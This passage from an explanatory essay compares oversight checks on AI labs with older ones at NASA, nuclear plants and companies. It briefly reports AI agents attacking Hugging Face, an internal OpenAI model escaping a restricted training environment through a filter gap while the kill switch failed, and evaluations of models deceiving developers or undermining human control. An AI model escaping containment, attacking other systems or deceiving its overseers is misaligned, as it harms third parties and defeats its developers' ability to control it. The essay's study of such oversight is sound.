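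NASA created a technical authority, which faced a hard test in June 2006. Bryan O'Connor, who had resigned from the shuttle program a decade earlier and was now NASA's safety chief, voted against launching Discovery because foam might still come off part of the fuel tank. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, also voted no. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could have waited on the space station for rescue. Discovery came home safely. O'Connor and Scolese therefore did not have a real veto, but the head of the agency had to hear their objection and take personal responsibility for rejecting it. In 2003, the engineers' worries about Columbia had stopped several levels below the administrator.

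### Inspectors at nuclear plants

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant. These resident inspectors have offices on site and can go almost anywhere unannounced. They may not own shares in the companies they inspect, and the commission normally moves them within seven years so they do not grow too close to the staff. The utilities pay most of the commission's costs, but the fees are compulsory and the utilities cannot choose their inspector. The commission can also close a plant, as it did at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators slept on duty.

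In 1979 the utilities set up their own reviewer, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams include experienced staff from other plants, and they grade each plant about every two years. Chief executives learn one another's grades in private, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) argues that this peer pressure worked because an accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. The peer pressure also needed the regulator's backing. The institute had complained about Peach Bottom for years, with little effect until the commission shut the plant.

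Unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from several a year per reactor in the early 1980s to fewer than one. Training and equipment improved and federal rules became stricter over the same period, so no one can say how much the inspectors or the peer reviews contributed.

Inspectors with access and legal power can still fail if they trust the company too much or hesitate to cost it money. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had considered ordering an inspection by the end of 2001 but let the plant run until February 2002. The commission's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced this decision. The owner had also given the commission misleading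 information.

### Arranged disagreement

A leadership team can also appoint a critic from its own ranks. In devil's advocacy, one member argues against a plan regardless of their own view. Charles Schwenk combined the existing experiments in 1990 and found that this tended to produce better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation. But in experiments Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, people had better ideas when someone really disagreed with them than when someone only played the part. An assigned critic could also prompt people to think of more arguments for what they already believed. A confident team may therefore become more confident after the exercise, because it can say it considered the objections.

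The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why. This makes criticism easier because giving reasons for failure can seem clever instead of disloyal. Klein wrote in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to identify the reasons correctly by 30%, but the 1989 experiment he cited did not test whether people's explanations were correct. In a later experiment by Klein and two colleagues, a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan for a flu epidemic more than listing pros and cons did. That could be useful in a firm that overrates itself, but nobody has shown that plans fail less often after a premortem.

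Both methods take little effort and are worth trying. But the team chooses the critic and can ignore him, so these methods mostly help teams that already want to find their mistakes. The space shuttle's programmers had a stronger check, a separate team whose job was to find real errors in their software.

### Why ethics programs may change little

Many large companies have a code of conduct, an ethics officer, training and a complaint hotline. American sentencing guidelines have encouraged such programs since 1991 by allowing lower fines for convicted companies whose programs are effective. Companies therefore have a reason to set up a program even if they don't expect it to change anyone's behavior.

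Enron had a 64-page code of ethics. In 1999 its directors set aside the code's rule on conflicts of interest so that the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, could run partnerships that did business with Enron. Those partnerships later helped hide Enron's losses. The code was clear enough, but the people who wanted the deals could waive it.

In 1999 Linda Treviño, Barbara Ley Toffler and two colleagues published a survey of more than 10,000 employees at six large American companies. The formal features of an ethics program mattered less to employees' reported behavior than whether leaders seemed to care about ethics and treated people fairly. Results were worst where employees thought the program existed to protect top managers from blame. In 2010 Jennifer Kish-Gephart and colleagues combined more than 100 studies and found no detectable effect from merely having a code of conduct, although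 enforcing one seemed to help. Much of this research relies on self-reports.

An organization that already believes it is good may take its ethics program as further proof, as Arthur Andersen may have done with the ethics advice it sold. An AI lab could treat its published principles the same way unless someone outside management can enforce them.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors had far more formal power than any ethics officer. The nonprofit board controlled the company and owed its duty to the mission, not to investors, and most members held no shares. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications".

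Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed it. According to the letter, the directors had told senior managers that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Altman returned as chief executive after five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

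OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, the chief executive, but could not keep the company running without its staff, computers and money. It also explained its decision badly, so employees had no evidence to weigh against their trust in Altman. They may have revolted out of devotion to OpenAI, or to protect an upcoming sale of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Some probably also thought the board had made a mistake. A law firm that reviewed the affair concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, though OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

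In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Directors must consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt a release.

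This gives the committee a clearer power than the old board had, and two state governments have an interest in whether the committee uses it. But both boards started with nearly the same members, and most of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so halting a major release would reduce the value of its endowment. The committee would also need the support of employees who own shares, as the board did in 2023.

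### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave people with no financial stake in the company the power to choose directors. In September 2023, it said the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust would own no Anthropic shares and would elect a growing part of the board, eventually a majority. The company chose the first trustees, and trustees choose their own successors. They serve one-year terms and receive advance notice of some major decisions.

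The trustees cannot stop a training run or a release themselves. They would have to elect directors willing to do it, and those directors would have to persuade or replace the managers. This could be too slow in an emergency, though it may work against gradual drift. The trustees also depend heavily on what Anthropic tells them, and they have said little publicly about how they judge the company.

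Anthropic's 2023 design also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise as the trust became more powerful. Anthropic reasoned that the arrangement was experimental and might need correcting. That is sensible, but it makes the trust's independence depend partly on who holds the votes, which matters more now that the company's shares trade publicly. The trustees have not yet had an open conflict with management, so nobody knows whether they would do better than OpenAI's board did in 2023.

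### METR's staff at Anthropic

Directors and trustees seldom test models themselves. Outside specialists can, but until recently they often saw a model only when it was finished and about to be released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm while a company uses it internally, and much of the danger depends on how well the company monitors the model. The attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 arose long before any final test.

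Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had begun to receive employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees work on company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove predefined kinds of sensitive information, and it decides which information qualifies.

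METR had already shown that it would disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI that speeds up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One fault was a staff survey that was too small and vaguely worded to provide much evidence about risk. Anthropic then gave METR more access.

The limits on publication have varied. Anthropic had a right to veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it removed nothing. It could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish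 its main conclusions about risk and say which important evidence was missing.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, since publishing a faster way to build AI could make the race more dangerous. But the redactions would also protect its commercial lead, and readers cannot tell which purpose mattered more. They have to trust METR's judgment instead of checking its reasoning.

Even so, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models as of July 15 had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning that AI is speeding up the company's research. The review agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low. It appeared 16 weeks after July 15, a long time for a company that builds new models every few months.

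*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic socially, and because Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit. Donations provide most of METR's funding, but it also lists access and tokens among the things AI companies have given it.

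Anthropic compares METR's staff to the government examiners who work inside large banks. The main difference is that a bank cannot send its examiners home. Bank examiners have still failed. According to a Senate investigation, about 65 worked at JPMorgan Chase when its London traders lost more than $6 billion in 2012, and the bank had kept important information from them. METR's six visitors, who have no legal powers, will probably miss more unless Anthropic's employees volunteer what they know.

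### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. They are capable groups, but their access is narrower than what Altman promised.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models try to undermine human control and whether OpenAI would notice. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the pilot's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way.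 If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

METR will look for bad behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model using rewards. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it gives outsiders little evidence for judging OpenAI.

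Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the limits of its check most clearly. The nonprofit has six weeks to study OpenAI's alignment tests, which are meant to detect faults such as deception. OpenAI approves the visiting staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. If Apollo is right that some of the worst dangers arise during internal use, the public will not hear about them from Transluce. But the complete report will go to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can act on it.

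Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 6% of its revenue in 2025 came from donations by OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees. Those donations came without conditions, but Transluce still has two possible conflicts of interest. OpenAI could attribute criticism to the donors at its rival, and critics could attribute praise to the access OpenAI gives Transluce.

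In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

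Restrictions on conversations between assessors and staff matter especially in an organization that trusts itself. Assessors can find a faulty test in the documents, but they are more likely to learn from staff that a manager demanded proof of danger before he would delay a release. Requiring engineers to ask before they speak to an assessor also exposes those who have something to say.

### Who can stop a training run

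None of these evaluators can stop anything at a lab. In 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its own work twice.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for the pause the company announced on August 18: the attack on Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI also moved resources to safety work.

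On September 20 an internal OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filter meant to block internet addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reported that the kill switch failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. A second failure so soon after the first pause suggests that a few weeks of extra attention had not been enough.

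The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will give up some speed after an obvious incident, and the Astra result was a warning rather than an accident. But people at NASA were also more careful soon after a disaster. It is harder to slow down over a vague worry in a year without incidents, when a rival is about to release a better model.

OpenAI has since rebuilt its controls. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. But the danger begins when something goes wrong, which can be long before the order. If nobody notices a problem for an hour, those 35 seconds are about 1% of the time the danger lasts. Detection and the willingness to give the order therefore matter more than the speed of the shutdown, and OpenAI's own staff control both.

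OpenAI also wants structured safety documents before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

Safety cases became a legal requirement for British offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. They rightly require the operator to show that the platform is safe. But a safety case did not prevent the loss of a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In 2009 the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had been full of errors. The people who prepared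 it had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise.

NASA's managers made the same mistake about foam. A safety case written by people who already believe the system is safe can make them more confident without making the system safer. The remedy is to give someone who wants to find errors the authority to reject it. British offshore operators need a regulator to accept their safety case, but no public authority has to accept OpenAI's.

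### What the law adds

A lab cannot withdraw from a law as it can from an agreement with an evaluator. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, which Transluce cannot publish. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size.

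The definition of an incident is narrow, so many near misses would not qualify. A loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Aviation handles near misses better. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report close calls confidentially to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator, and they can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation that they report promptly.

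SB 53 also forbids labs from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The largest developers must provide an anonymous channel for reports and pass them on to directors every quarter. This is much better than what OceanGate's whistleblower had. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious risks, so an ordinary engineer or a contractor may not qualify.

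Staff at AI labs have needed protection to criticize their employers. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologized, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise.

There is fairly good evidence that insiders find things others miss, and that financial rewards encourage them to speak up. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of the cases that staff or outsiders exposed, compared with 7% for the securities regulator. In health care, where a whistleblower can often claim part of the money the government recovers, employees revealed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. SB 53 offers no such reward. A lab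 employee may own shares worth millions of dollars, so protection from dismissal removes only part of the risk of speaking up.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies that signed the safety chapter of the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI have promised to promote a healthy risk culture. They should let staff challenge decisions, avoid rewarding excessive risk and not retaliate against people who raise concerns. One suggested sign of success is an anonymous survey in which staff say they feel comfortable raising concerns. In an organization with a strong shared belief, however, everyone may feel comfortable because nobody disagrees. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission can fine companies that break the act.

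American testing of AI models before release began voluntarily in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a federal institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test their models. A June 2026 executive order set out a voluntary framework for giving the government access to models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. An October analysis in *Lawfare* called the result a licensing system in practice.

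The government therefore has more power to stop a release than any evaluator inside a lab. But companies need published criteria to know what would make a model acceptable, and the public needs them to know whether officials acted on safety grounds. Without such criteria, officials can also favor one company or punish another, which is a serious worry after the courts' findings in Anthropic's dispute with the military. Testing just before release misses what happens during training and internal use.

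### What carries over to AI

Several of these older checks require no special knowledge of the technology. A lab could let someone who isn't responsible for its deadlines refuse a training run, and require the chief executive to sign any decision to overrule that person. Governments could choose the evaluators, rotate them and pay them from compulsory fees. Anthropic has promised a proposal by December 15 on how governments might support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Whistleblower protection and confidential near-miss reporting should also carry over, because people can notice that something is wrong without measuring precisely how wrong it is.

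Other checks depend on standards and technical knowledge that the AI field does not yet have. A nuclear inspector can compare a valve with a written specification, and certifiers of submersibles know a lot about titanium hulls. Nobody has agreed on a limit for how often a model may deceive its users. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said at a conference in October that evaluators' inconsistent methods made their results hard to compare. Safety cases, certification and grades from peers will be weak until such standards exist, although attempting them may help to create the standards.

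Peer review is also harder for AI labs than it was for American utilities in 1979. The utilities mostly served separate territories, so they could show one another their weaknesses without losing customers. AI labs share the utilities' fear that one company's disaster would hurt them all, but they compete for the same customers and researchers. A common evaluator can help. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that let one outside group examine similar risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

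The table sets the checks against the five questions, with nuclear inspectors and NASA's technical authority for comparison.

| Check | Who appoints it? | What can it see? | What can it publish? | What can it stop? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident nuclear inspectors | Federal regulator | Almost the whole plant, unannounced | Most findings | A plant, through the regulator | Utilities, through compulsory fees |
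| NASA's technical authority | NASA's leaders | Technical requirements and requests to waive them | Little; it records dissent internally | Waivers, unless the administrator overrules it | NASA |
| OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee | Existing directors | Internal safety information, including Transluce's full report | What it chooses | Releases; it can also replace directors | The foundation, which depends on OpenAI shares |
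| Anthropic's trust | Existing trustees | Mostly what Anthropic tells it | Little so far | Nothing directly; it can change directors | Trustees own no Anthropic shares |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic chooses METR | About what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Findings, after redactions | Nothing | Mainly METR's donors |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | An agreed part of its work | Findings, after redactions | Nothing | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers its computing |
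| OpenAI's halt system and safety cases | OpenAI | Training and internal use | What OpenAI chooses | Training and model output | OpenAI |
| SB 53 | California | Incident reports, risk summaries and staff disclosures | Anonymized yearly summaries from 2027 | Nothing directly; it allows fines | Taxpayers |
| EU code and AI Act | European Commission | Safety documents and incident reports | Limited by confidentiality rules | The Commission can restrict a model in the EU | Taxpayers |
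| US testing before release | Federal government | Models that companies submit | Little so far | Nothing under the framework; export controls have stopped models | Taxpayers |
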